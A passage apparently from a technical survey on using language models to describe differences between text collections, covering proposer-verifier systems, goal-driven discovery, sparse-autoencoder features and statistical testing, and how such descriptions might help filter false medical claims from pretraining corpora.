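|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie, no tuning, no verifier | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 7% |
| GPT-3 Curie, no tuning, with verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 31% |
| GPT-3 Curie, tuned, with verifier | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 61% |
| GPT-3 Davinci, tuned, with verifier | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 76% |
| Phrases from the training data only, with verifier | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 | 19% |

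Davinci has 175 billion parameters, and Zhong and colleagues give Curie's size as 13 billion. Adding the verifier, tuning the proposer and using a larger proposer each significantly improved the result (p < 0.01). The researchers did not test a tuned proposer without the verifier, so the experiment does not show how much the verifier adds after tuning. However, they noticed that the tuned proposer still suggested some phrases that were irrelevant or about a single sample, and that the verifier removed them.

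The last row is a control for memorisation. Many of the 54 tasks concern common subjects, so a proposer might do well just by repeating phrases from its training. A version that could only choose among those phrases found a close description for 10 tasks, while the tuned Curie model found one for 33. Training must therefore have taught the proposer to write suitable new phrases.

The figures depend on a user reading all five phrases. The top-ranked phrase from the best version had the same meaning as a human description in only 13 of the 54 tasks. Including the second phrase raised that to 26, and including all five raised it to 31. The top phrase was at least a close match in 32 tasks, or 59%.

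The ratings also depend on the human descriptions being correct, and sometimes they were not. For example, the researchers rated the phrase "is a plot summary of a film" as unrelated, but it described its dataset better than the human annotation did.

None of the human descriptions the paper lists is about whether a text is true. The closest, "asks for factual information", describes forum questions, and the system's best phrase for it was "is a request for immigration related questions". The benchmark is therefore evidence that the system can recognise differences in topic, opinion and style, but not that it would notice that one collection is less accurate than another.

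### Comparison with a human expert

In the 54 tasks, somebody had already sorted the texts into classes, but a developer exploring a corpus often has only clusters, groups of similar texts that a program has found. Zhong and colleagues divided 9,992 sentences from Wikipedia articles into 64 clusters and picked ten at random. For each, a member of the research team read 20 samples and wrote a description. He then read the system's five phrases and chose the one he thought best. Crowdworkers used both descriptions to judge pairs of sentences, one from the cluster and one from outside it.

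The system's phrases had an average classification accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the expert's descriptions. That difference, across ten clusters, is too small to show that the system was better. The system also had some advantages, since it could check its phrases on far more than 20 samples and the expert picked the best of five. But the result suggests that a person who reads five suggestions can label a cluster about as well as one who reads 20 samples and writes a label from scratch, and probably in less time.

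### Scores from an earlier generation of models

The benchmark scores come from 2022 models and are a poor guide to what such a system could do now. The models' sizes are also uncertain. EleutherAI compared OpenAI's models with the published results for GPT-3 and found that Curie closely matched the 6.7-billion-parameter version, which is about half the size that Zhong and colleagues give. Curie's size is only inferred from this match, because OpenAI had not published it.

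Nobody can rerun the original proposer, because OpenAI withdrew Curie and Davinci in January 2024. Zhong and colleagues released a substitute based on the open model T5. They thought it was roughly comparable but did not test it rigorously. Current models accept much longer prompts, so a proposer no longer has to work from ten short samples.

Although the original models have dated, later systems still propose differences first and then check them on more text. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), for example, the user states a goal, and in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the candidate differences come from a model's internal features.

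### Limits of short descriptions

To measure the verifier's mistakes, Zhong and colleagues gave it the human description for each of the 54 tasks and checked how well it separated the two classes. Larger and tuned verifiers did better, but even the best scored well below 1. Some of the shortfall may be due to poor human descriptions, but a good phrase can still be left out of the top five because the verifier misjudges it. Ordinary software is better at some checks, such as detecting hyperlinks, which a simple rule does more reliably than the verifier did. Zhong and colleagues propose giving the verifier one component for calculations and another for looking up information in outside sources.

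Judging truth would require looking things up, but the verifier sees only two samples and a phrase. It has to judge a phrase like "makes more false claims" from what it learned in training, which may include the myth in question. Crowdworkers would not solve the problem, because the definition of h relies on their opinion. If most of them believed that coughing can stop a heart attack, pages that say so would count as accurate.

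Unlike numbers, phrases can mean different things to different people, which would be a problem even with a perfect verifier. Zhong and colleagues cite research in which annotators from different social backgrounds disagreed about which sentences were offensive. A majority vote produces a single answer without showing how divided the voters were. A developer who reads that the removed pages are "more offensive" would need to know who judged them, and Zhong and colleagues write that future systems should take the reader's background into account.

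A single short phrase may also be too simple to describe the difference. Suppose D₁ is half French recipes and half English court opinions, while D₀ is half English recipes and half French court opinions. "Is in French" and "is a recipe" both score 0.5, because each fits half of each collection. "Is a French recipe" scores 0.75 but leaves out D₁'s court opinions. Only a compound description, "is a French recipe or an English court opinion", scores 1.

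Real collections usually differ in several ways, and a phrase can score well while describing only one of them. For example, a filter might disproportionately remove pages that mention medicines and pages written in dialect. If the first phrase describes only the mentions of medicines, a user who stops there will miss the effect on dialect. Users can read further down the ranked list, but the ranking doesn't ensure that the next phrase describes a different property. Zhong and colleagues suggest that later systems could join several phrases with logical connectives such as "and". They also accept that some differences may be impossible to describe, because people can recognise things they can't put into words.

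## Descriptions guided by a goal, and other ways to compare corpora

A phrase can describe a real difference between two collections and still be useless to the person who asked for it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pages from health forums and 10,000 from hospital websites, and wants to know which treatments the forums recommend more often. A proposer and verifier that aren't given this question may well return "is written in the first person". The phrase would distinguish the two collections, but the developer already knew that forum users write about themselves.

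Some differences between corpora are true by definition. Zhong and colleagues imagine a researcher who compares high-scoring essays with low-scoring ones to learn about writing style. The description "achieves higher scores" fits the first group perfectly, but the researcher learns nothing about style from it.

### Adding a goal

The D5 task, defined in 2023, is short for goal-driven discovery of differences between text distributions via language descriptions. The user supplies two collections of text and a sentence or two about where they came from and what the user wants to know. Each description of how the collections differ is then judged by two separate standards.

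The first is validity, which measures whether the difference is real. Let T(h, x) be how certain people are, from 0 to 1, that description h is true of text x. In practice this is the average answer of three crowdworkers. Then

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over set A − average of T(h, x) over set B

If 40% of the forum pages and 15% of the hospital pages recommend a home remedy, the description "recommends a home remedy" has a validity of 0.25. The classification accuracy used by the earlier system measures the same thing on another scale, and would be 0.625 here.

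The second standard is relevance, which raters score as 0, 1 or 2. For the developer's question, "recommends a home remedy" would get a 2. "Mentions honey" might get a 1, because it hints at a treatment without naming one, and "is written in the first person" would get a 0.

The D5 system proposes and checks 60 candidates much as the earlier system did, but it adds the goal to the proposer's prompt. Its verifier, based on the open model Flan-T5, estimates each candidate's validity. The system works on one half of each collection, the exploration half, and people check the results on the other, the validation half. If the exploration half happened to contain an unusual number of posts about ginger tea, the system might propose "recommends ginger tea", and people checking the validation half would find that the difference was a coincidence.

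### SynD5 and OpenD5

To test whether goals help, Zhong and colleagues built SynD5, a set of 300 problems with known answers. A language model wrote pairs of collections that differed in two ways, chosen from topic, genre and language. One difference was relevant to the goal and the other was a distractor. For example, one collection might be English texts about sports and the other French texts about art, when the goal is to find differences in topic. The distractor separated the collections completely, while the relevant difference held for 60% to 100% of the texts.

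Each version of the system gave one answer per problem, and another language model judged whether it meant the same as the correct one.

| Proposer | Goal and verifier | Verifier only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

The goal, the verifier and the stronger proposer each helped, but even the best version failed on almost three quarters of the problems. The distractors probably explain part of this, because the verifier would have given a nearly perfect score to any candidate that mentioned the language.

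Zhong and colleagues also gathered OpenD5, a set of 675 problems drawn from real data, with answers that nobody knew in advance. It contains 4.4 million texts, and the collections average about 17,000 texts each. Only ten problems concern health, including one that compares doctors' notes on patients with and without pneumonia. Another problem compares lies with honest statements by players of the board game Diplomacy.

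For 100 of these problems, three of the researchers rated candidate descriptions without knowing whether the proposer had been given the goal. They rated 79% of the descriptions fully relevant when the proposer had the goal and 52% when it did not. The raters agreed only moderately, but each of them found the descriptions more relevant when the proposer had the goal.

### Testing many descriptions at once

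A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference existed. Researchers often accept a result when this is below 0.05. Suppose the developer tests 60 descriptions of the health pages, and every one of them actually fits both sets equally well. About three will pass anyway, and the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 60 ≈ 0.0008. This guards against even one false result but discards many true ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false results among those accepted. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

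pₖ ≤ (k / m) · q

and accepts the first k results. Here q is the share of false results that the user will tolerate.

On OpenD5, the system kept candidates with a p-value below 0.001 and reported 3,296 discoveries. With 60 candidates in each direction for 675 problems, it ran about 81,000 tests, so chance would account for roughly 80 discoveries. The verifier's errors are a bigger worry. If Flan-T5 misclassified formal text as citing research, the system would report that hospital pages cite more research even if they did not, and a larger sample would only make the p-value smaller.

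People therefore had to check the discoveries, and checking 21 of them cost about $1,500. With q at 10%, 13 of the 21 passed, so the thirteenth-smallest p-value was at most 13/21 × 0.10 ≈ 0.062. One that passed was that reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary more often mention a lack of legroom. The verifier estimated this discovery's validity at 0.38, but the estimate from crowdworkers' answers was 0.16. The verifier's estimate was also higher for the other four discoveries that Zhong and colleagues discuss in detail. They picked the 21 by hand, partly because these seemed likely to pass, so the success rate is weak evidence about the remaining discoveries.

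A valid and relevant description can still mislead. For example, women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's did, but women may mention people of all kinds more often. Zhong and colleagues also warn that crowdworkers can't judge descriptions that need expert knowledge. A crowdworker can see that one of the health pages recommends a drug but may not know whether the dose is safe.

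### Fitting several descriptions together

D5 scores each description separately, so it may return "complains about rude staff" and "mentions unhelpful, rude staff" as two discoveries. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, built statistical models whose parameters are descriptions, and fitted several at once. To tell two sets of pages apart, such a model gives each description φ a weight w:

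log-odds that page x is from set A = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

φ(x) is 1 if the description is true of the page and 0 otherwise. Suppose "recommends a home remedy" has a weight of 2 and "cites a study" has a weight of −1. The odds that a page comes from the forums are then e² ≈ 7.4 to 1 if it only recommends a remedy, and e¹ ≈ 2.7 to 1 if it also cites a study.

Because a computer can't adjust a phrase in small steps like a number, the method replaces each phrase with a direction in embedding space and adjusts that direction until the model fits. It then shows a language model some texts sorted along the direction and asks it for a phrase that describes those at the far end. Finally, it removes the least useful phrase, searches for a better one, and repeats. A phrase that marks the same pages as an existing one adds little to the fit, which should discourage redundant phrases, though the method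 still produces some.

In tests with known answers, the method reached an average F1 score of 0.64 at sorting texts into described groups, compared with 0.27 for simply prompting a language model for descriptions. On a task with 20 classes of news article, each defined by topic, place and language, the method scored 0.73 and prompting scored 0.51. The method's main drawback is that it is slow, because a language model has to check every candidate phrase against every text.

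### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder avoids most of those checks. It is a small neural network that converts a text's embedding, or a language model's internal activations, into a longer list of numbers, called features, and learns to reconstruct the original from them. Only a few features can be nonzero for any given text, so each tends to correspond to one recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs. A program can compute all the features in one pass and needs a language model only to name the interesting ones.

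Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used this idea in a method called HypotheSAEs. It trains an autoencoder on the texts, selects the features that best predict which collection a text belongs to, and asks GPT-4o to describe each selected feature. The name may fit the feature poorly, so they proved a limit on how much this can cost. The separation score S of a feature is the difference in the share of set A pages between pages with the feature and pages without it. For the description of that feature,

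S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (share of pages without the feature or without the concept, whichever is lower)

Precision and recall measure how well the feature and its description pick out the same pages. Suppose 80% of the health pages with some feature come from the forums, compared with 45% of those without it, so S is 0.35. If the lower of precision and recall is 0.9 and the share in the denominator is 95%, δ is about 0.105, and the description's separation score is at least 0.245.

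This score gives rare differences more weight than validity does. If the claim that coughing stops a heart attack appears on 1% of the forum pages and none of the hospital pages, the validity is 0.01. Every page with the claim comes from set A, compared with about half of the pages without it, so the separation score is about 0.5. However, a feature found on only a handful of pages can reach the same score by luck.

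Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods on news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Each method proposed 20 descriptions per dataset, and the table shows how many still predicted the outcome on new texts after a Bonferroni correction.

| Method | Source of candidates | Significant, out of 60 | Cost on speeches | Time on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
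| HypotheSAEs | Autoencoder features | 45 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
| Natural-language parameters | Directions turned into phrases | 24 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| BERTopic | Clusters of similar texts | 23 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | A language model shown labelled examples | 20 | $11.02 | 10 hours |

Movva and colleagues ran the two slow methods on only 20,000 of the 114,000 speeches to limit the cost. Variety also raises the count, which helps a method that starts from many separate features.

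Jiang and colleagues used a ready-made autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on the activations of Llama 3.3. For each feature, they calculated the share of texts in each collection that activated it and subtracted one share from the other. This cost between an eighth and a half as much as asking language models to compare the texts. *LatentDiff* (2026) applies a similar feature-by-feature comparison to images.

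They also showed that such tools can uncover a flaw in training data. In a sample of 10,000 examples used to fine-tune a model called Tulu-3, they noticed that the word "hope" tended to appear in answers to mathematical questions. Many of these answers contained "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to produce this phrase, and sometimes included it in answers to programming questions too. A language model asked to look for odd patterns in the same data had not found this one.

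For the health pages, an autoencoder might show that forum pages more often activate features for home remedies, personal stories and distrust of doctors. It can only detect concepts for which it has a feature. Around 4,000 features in Jiang and colleagues' autoencoder had no label, possibly because the company that built it had removed many it considered harmful, so the comparison might miss a difference in dangerous advice. A statistical correction is also essential, because testing 61,521 labelled features at a significance level of 0.05 would produce about 3,000 false positives even if no real differences existed. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that generating hypotheses on this scale should be paired with testing on the same scale.

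In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders work better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. A developer who already suspects that the data contains the myth about coughing would do better to search for it directly.

### Differences that depend on the subject

Suppose colds come up more often on the forums than on the hospital sites. "Recommends honey" would then be more common in set A even if both kinds of site gave the same advice about colds. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, cite a similar case from politics, where talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party because some states have more public land than others. Their method therefore lets the researcher name a covariate, a property such as the medical condition, and searches for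 differences among pages about the same condition.

Comparing pages on the same subject can also reveal differences hidden in the totals. Suppose 2% of the pages in each set are about heart attacks, and 30% of those pages in set A recommend coughing, but only 2% of those in set B do. The gap is 28 percentage points on these pages but only 0.56 points overall. Xu and colleagues subtract each subject's average from the feature values and from the labels that mark which set each page came from. They then weight each page in inverse proportion to how common its subject is, so heart attacks count as much as colds.

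A second case needs another method. Imagine that both sets have equal numbers of pages on colds and bacterial pneumonia.

| Pages that recommend antibiotics | Forums | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Colds | 40% | 5% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 50% | 85% |
| Both together | 45% | 45% |

Antibiotics treat bacterial pneumonia but don't cure colds, so the forums are worse on both subjects even though the totals are identical. Subtracting averages doesn't help, because the two differences still cancel. Xu and colleagues handle this by adding interaction terms, which let a feature have a different weight for each subject. Many medical claims are true in one situation and false in another, so comparisons of accuracy will probably run into this problem often.

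One test of the methods used summaries of congressional bills with planted differences in three topics. When those topics were rarest in one of the collections, ordinary feature selection reached an F1 score of 0.230, about the same as a random baseline (0.228). Subtracting averages and reweighting raised the score to 0.534. Only interaction terms recovered differences that reversed between subjects. But the researcher has to know which covariate matters and have its value for every page.

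### Whether newer models do better

GPT-4 beat text-davinci-003 on SynD5, but there appears to be no published rerun with models from 2025 or 2026. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It compared two models' answers to the same questions. One language model read about 20 pairs of answers and proposed a difference between them. Another used that description to judge which model had written each answer in a fresh set. The researchers then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

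The first test compared two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one with instructions to adopt a persona. In all four runs for each of 36 personas, at least one description identified the persona, even though the questions concerned other traits. Using a typical description to rank one answer from each copy would give the correct order 94% of the time.

Real changes to models were harder to describe. After an ordinary Llama model was trained on another model's written reasoning, the corresponding figure was 70% to 74%, depending on the set of questions. On one set, an average of 25 of the 50 proposed differences held up.

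These results suggest that current models can reliably propose and check strong, concrete differences, but the task is easier than comparing health pages. Both models answered the same questions, so their texts covered the same subjects, and Pope and colleagues had chosen personas that show up clearly in writing.

Language models can still miss rare differences, such as a myth that appears on one health page in a hundred. Jiang and colleagues hid 10 unusual texts among 990 from the Pile and asked a language model to find the odd combinations in them, such as Croatian text full of emojis. Its success depended on the order of the texts, while the autoencoder recovered the combinations. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a language model that proposed differences directly and had access to the covariates scored 0.410 when the relevant topics were common and 0.080 when they were rare.

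### Counting, searching and topic models

A developer who knows what to look for often doesn't need a proposer. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar et al., 2024) uses exact counts and searches over whole corpora to measure, among other things, how often short word sequences occur, how much text is toxic and how much overlaps with test questions. A search for "cough" near "heart attack" would find every health page where the two appear close together, however rare such pages are. But it would also return pages that correct the myth, and it would miss a post that recommends "forceful breathing" during a "cardiac arrest".

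Counts of word sequences can also suggest differences that nobody expected, but a person has to interpret them. Movva and colleagues note that Democrats in Congress say "oil companies" more often, but the count doesn't show whether they are praising or criticising the companies. Their own method produced the description "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". Adding 33 such descriptions to a list of 300 known partisan phrases raised the score for predicting a speaker's party from 0.61 to 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

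Other tools reduce word counts to a single number. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for two corpora with identical word frequencies and 1 bit for two with no words in common:

JSD(P, Q) = H(½P + ½Q) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

P and Q are the word frequencies of the two corpora, and H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable a word drawn from them is. DCLM and OpenWebText were the closest pair at 0.023 bits, and FineWeb-Edu was further from each of the other corpora than they were from one another. Two halves of the same corpus differed by at most 0.0015 bits, so the gaps aren't sampling noise. But the number doesn't show which words cause the gaps. Changing "can" to "cannot" in every claim about coughing would also reverse the advice while barely changing the number.

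Topic models give more detail at little cost. BERTopic was the cheapest method in Movva and colleagues' comparison, and its descriptions of congressional bills matched the known topics more closely than those of HypotheSAEs. Older topic models return only lists of words. One list, for requests to ChatGPT, began "ar prompt description detailed", and Zhong and colleagues had to read the requests to learn that they were about writing prompts for an image generator. Their own method produced the label "requesting graphic design prompts". A topic model of the health pages might group "chest", "pain", "aspirin" and "cough" and show that this topic is more common on forums, but it would put the myth and its correction in the same topic.

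Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, propose showing people examples. One of their tools finds prototypes, typical items that are common in one dataset and scarce in the other. Another finds the items that would have to be removed for the same properties to matter equally for a task in both datasets. They also use a language model to define readable attributes for text. For the health pages, a prototype might be a forum post describing a home cure, and the developer would have to work out which part of it was typical. Babbar and colleagues consider the methods of *What's In My Big Data?* best suited to comparing text.

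### No agreed unit of difference

These tools give different results partly because they measure different things, and there is no accepted standard for choosing between them. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. The researchers often spoke of the "diversity" or "similarity" of a model's outputs but had no common way to measure either. One had asked for stories about a boy and his pet and got many plots, but the boy was always Joe and the dog always Fido, and she didn't know whether to call the stories similar. Reif and colleagues conclude that text has no agreed units of variation and that no single measure captures all the ways texts can differ.

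The interviews were about model outputs, but the same question arises for the health pages. Two posts may recommend the same useless cure through different anecdotes, and a developer interested in truthfulness would count them as alike. The developer would count two posts that differ only by the word "not" as opposites. Most of the measures above would rate the first pair as different and the second as similar.

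Most of the researchers relied on reading outputs, which one called an "impression test", but they found large numbers of texts overwhelming. Reif and colleagues built a tool that draws many outputs as overlapping paths through a graph, and tested it on three groups of 40 to 47 people. The graph helped people judge which of two sets was more varied, but a plain list of the texts worked better for identifying specific differences.

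## From a description to a cleaned corpus

After getting a list of phrases that describe how two collections differ, a developer still has to clean the corpus. This means deciding which differences are faults, choosing a way to find the pages with those faults, and checking that removing them helps.

### A procedure in six steps

Suppose the developer wants to remove false medical claims from the health pages of a web corpus.

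1. The developer chooses two collections whose difference might reveal a defect, such as pages from hospital websites and pages from sites with poor credibility ratings.
2. A proposer suggests descriptions from samples of each collection.
3. A verifier checks every description on pages the proposer hasn't seen, and people check the promising ones.
4. Someone who knows the subject decides which descriptions mark a defect. "Advises readers to stop taking insulin" probably does, but "mentions a price" does not.
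5. The developer turns the chosen descriptions into a filter and runs it on the whole corpus.
6. The developer trains one model on the filtered corpus and another on the original, and compares how truthfully they answer.

People are still needed in step 3 because the verifier is only a rough guide. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.71 with crowdworkers' estimates for the discoveries that Zhong and colleagues reported from their goal-driven system.

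Step 5 is harder than it looks if the verifier works by comparing two pages, because a filter has to judge each page alone. Running a large verifier on billions of pages would also be expensive. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *CritiQ*, dealt with both problems when they selected training text by written quality criteria. A large model compared 25,000 pairs of texts, and a small one learned to give each text a score s such that

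P(a is better than b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_a − s_b)))

A text that scores one point more than another should therefore win 73% of comparisons between them. The small model then scored the entire collection. The researchers sampled each text with a probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is its score, instead of keeping only texts above a threshold. At τ = 1, a text with one more point was 2.7 times as likely to enter the training set. A good page with a mistakenly low score was less likely to be included, but it wasn't ruled out.

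*UltraX* (2026) uses descriptions in a simpler kind of cleaning. A language model reads 15 samples from a web dataset and lists its common noise patterns, such as navigation bars. *UltraX* separately prompts a model to improve the cleaning instructions for that dataset. The instructions allow deletions but no rewriting, and target advertisements, boilerplate and gibberish. Step 4 is easy here because almost anyone would call these defects, but it is much harder for a medical claim.

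### Which two collections to compare

| Pair | What a description can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and suspect sources | Habits of unreliable publishers | Sources also differ in subject, format and tone |
| Kept and discarded pages | What a filter removes | False pages that the filter missed are mixed in with the accurate ones |
| The corpus before and after a filter | How much the training text as a whole has changed | Most pages are in both collections |

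Comparing trusted with suspect sources is the most direct way to look for unknown defects, but the results may mostly describe what kind of website each page came from. Jiang and colleagues searched 5,000 texts from the Pile for concepts that unexpectedly occur together. They found that questions and answers appeared with software, and biographies with category labels. When they read the texts, they saw that the first group were Stack Exchange-style discussions and the second were Wikipedia articles. Comparing hospitals' pages with remedy sellers' pages could easily return "describes a clinic's services" and "has customer reviews".

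The kept and discarded pages are better suited to auditing a filter. If a developer learned that the pages removed by C4's word list were more often "written in African American English", they would know the filter had a fault without checking which of those pages were true.

Comparing the corpus before and after filtering shows the same differences in a weaker form. Let d be the share of pages that the filter discards. For any description,

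share before − share after = d × (share of discarded pages − share of kept pages)

Suppose a filter discards 10% of the corpus, and 60% of the discarded pages mention a medicine, compared with 10% of the kept pages. The gap is 50 percentage points between the discarded and kept pages, but only 5 points between the corpus before and after filtering. The description "mentions a medicine" would score 0.75 in the first comparison and 0.525 in the second, so a verifier that checks 400 pairs could easily miss the second difference.

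This comparison is more useful when the developer has rewritten pages, because each page then has two versions on the same subject. If rewriting had removed details from many pages, as it did from Maini and colleagues' page about the Duluth lynchings, comparing the versions might return the description "leaves out dates and places".

### Flaws that descriptions have exposed

The closest evidence that descriptions help people find defects comes from three datasets that Zhong and colleagues examined with their 2022 system. All three contain labelled examples for training or testing classifiers and are far smaller than a pretraining corpus.

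Researchers had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can distinguish subjective from objective sentences. The system described the subjective class as "is a quote from a film review" and the objective class as "is a plot summary of a film". Zhong and colleagues checked the 2004 paper that introduced the dataset and confirmed this. SUBJ contains 5,000 snippets from the review site Rotten Tomatoes and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries on the film database IMDb. Several recent papers had used it, apparently without knowing where the sentences came from. A developer who trained a filter on SUBJ to remove opinions from a corpus might end up removing film criticism. The "objective" sentences wouldn't help a filter identify true statements either, since many of them describe fictional events.

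MNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies or contradicts the second. The system received only the second sentences. It described those from contradicting pairs as "contains a negative statement" and "has a negative verb". Some models trained on MNLI use this pattern as a shortcut and predict a contradiction whenever they see a word like "not". The system rediscovered this flaw, which other researchers had already found in 2018. The flaw matters for truthfulness because checking a page against a reference text is the same kind of task. A checker with this shortcut could decide that "coughing does not stop a heart attack" contradicts a medical encyclopedia that agrees with it.

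The third dataset contains text messages labelled as spam or legitimate. According to the system, the spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". Zhong and colleagues tested whether this affected a classifier that was 99% accurate on messages from the same dataset. They gave it ten messages from their own research correspondence, each with a link, and it labelled all ten as spam. When they removed the links, it labelled none as spam.

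The spam test is the strongest of the three cases because the researchers changed only one property of each message, which shows that the links caused the classifier's mistakes. Ten messages is a small sample, but if they had been drawn at random from legitimate messages with links, the result would imply with 95% confidence that the classifier flags at least 74% of such messages.

In each case a person still had to interpret the phrase. Zhong and colleagues write that the people responsible for a dataset must decide whether a correlation is a bug. They add that developers who know about a shortcut can train a model to do well on the group of examples it handles worst, such as contradictions without a negation. But Zhong and colleagues did not repair any of the datasets and train a new model on the result.

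Jiang and colleagues went a little further and traced a phrase from the data to a model's behaviour. Tulu-3 had learned to write "I hope it is correct" from its fine-tuning data, where the phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the examples. They tested Tulu-3 on new questions that varied five properties, and it produced the phrase mainly when a question had several parts and a named character. The Llama model they used for comparison never produced it. The researchers didn't remove the phrase from the data and retrain the model.

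### Difference and truth

A description can help a reader see how two collections differ, but not which one is accurate. Swapping the collections would only reverse the scores. Accuracy has to be judged some other way, such as by the reputation of the sources or by the person in step 4.

In an invented example, accurate and false pages differ mainly in tone. A developer collects 1,000 accurate pages from hospitals and 1,000 false ones from companies that sell remedies.

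| Tone | Accurate pages | False pages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-spoken | 200 | 700 |
| Academic | 800 | 300 |

The description "is plain-spoken" fits 70% of the false pages and 20% of the accurate ones, so it scores 0.75. New samples from the same sites would confirm it, because the difference in tone is real.

Here, a filter that discards plain-spoken pages removes 700 false pages and reduces the false share from 50% to 27%. But it also removes 200 accurate pages, including one that reads "Coughing won't stop a heart attack. Call an ambulance." It keeps 300 false pages, including one with footnotes and Latin terms that claims rhythmic coughing restores blood flow to the heart muscle.

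The filter may do worse on the rest of the corpus. Suppose patients on a support forum write plainly nine times out of ten, whether they are right or wrong. The filter would discard 90% of both the accurate and the false posts, leaving the same proportion of errors in a much smaller collection. A model trained on what remained would have fewer correct answers to learn from in the everyday language people use to ask questions. If models also associate a formal style with truthfulness, as Joshi and colleagues suggest they might, they would be most likely to repeat the errors that remained.

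A developer can detect this problem with a rewriting test like the one Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran on quality classifiers. If the filter keeps an academic page but discards a plain-language rewrite of it, the filter is responding to tone.

### Matched comparisons

If the developer had first matched the pages by tone, tone would not have appeared as a difference. In the invented example, the developer can pair 200 plain-spoken false pages with the 200 plain-spoken accurate ones, and 300 academic accurate pages with the 300 academic false ones. Each side then has 500 pages, 40% of them plain-spoken, so the description "is plain-spoken" scores 0.5. The developer can also match pages by medical condition. Guo and colleagues grouped texts by length before having a model compare them, to limit any bias toward longer or shorter texts.

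Matching removes only the differences that the developer has thought of. It also discards data, since half of the 2,000 pages in the example have no partner, and matching on several properties at once would leave even fewer matched pages. The remaining differences may have nothing to do with truth. Once the pages are matched for condition and tone, the best description might be "names a product for sale", which would also fit a hospital leaflet about asthma inhalers.

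Comparing true and false versions of the same claim is a stricter form of matching. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which examines how models respond to factual errors, builds these versions from multiple-choice exam questions. Putting each possible answer into the same sentence gives one true statement and three false ones that are otherwise almost identical. The full set has 35,120 statements in five languages.

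But it is hard to describe in a short phrase what such false statements have in common. "Beijing is the capital of Japan" and "Sunspots increase every one hundred years" share little apart from being false. These pairs are therefore more useful for testing a verifier than for finding new descriptions. If a verifier separates hospital pages from remedy sellers' pages but picks the false statement in only half of the matched pairs, it is probably classifying text by its style.

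The false versions also have to be free of accidental clues. If somebody made them by adding "not" to true statements, the system would return "contains a negative statement", as it did for MNLI. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a way to check for such clues, in which researchers train a model on the claims alone, without evidence, and measure how well it predicts which are true. Models trained on newly generated claims scored closer to chance than models trained on SciFact, an existing set of scientific claims, so the new claims probably contained fewer clues. A score slightly above chance doesn't necessarily mean the claims contain clues, because a model may know some of the facts from pretraining.

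A verifier that passes this test on exam questions could still fail on popular myths. A myth may appear thousands of times in the verifier's training text, whereas the wrong answers to an exam question are mostly mistakes that few people make.

The most direct fix is to give the verifier outside evidence, as Zhong and colleagues proposed. *InFi-Check* (2026) trained a fact-checking model for a related purpose, finding errors in text written by language models. Its 15,660 training examples, drawn from news and encyclopedia articles, include claims and evidence sentences. A verifier like this could reject the academic page about coughing and keep the plainly worded correction if it retrieved a reliable medical source.

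Once the verifier has evidence, the description can be used to choose which pages to check rather than to identify false ones. Suppose "gives instructions for a medical emergency" fits one page in 200. Checking only those pages would take about 0.5% as many fact-checks as checking the whole corpus, although a classifier that uses less compute than fact-checking would first have to find them. The filter would then remove pages that the evidence contradicts, whatever their tone. Myths on other pages would remain in the corpus.

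### The missing experiment

No study published by late 2026 appears to have used descriptions of this kind to clean a pretraining corpus and then measured whether the model became more truthful. Several projects have carried out parts of this procedure for other purposes.

*CritiQ* comes closest to the full sequence. For each of three fields (code, mathematics and logic), people chose the better text in about 30 pairs. GPT-4o wrote criteria to explain their choices and revised the criteria after seeing where they failed. A second model applied each criterion separately, and a majority vote decided which text was better. On new pairs, this method matched the human choice 87% of the time on average, compared with 76% when the second model judged quality without criteria. Guo and colleagues then continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on either selected text or a random sample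 from the same source.

| Average test score | Random sample | Selected text |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 44.2% | 53.9% |
| Mathematics | 22.2% | 26.0% |
| Logic | 30.1% | 34.4% |

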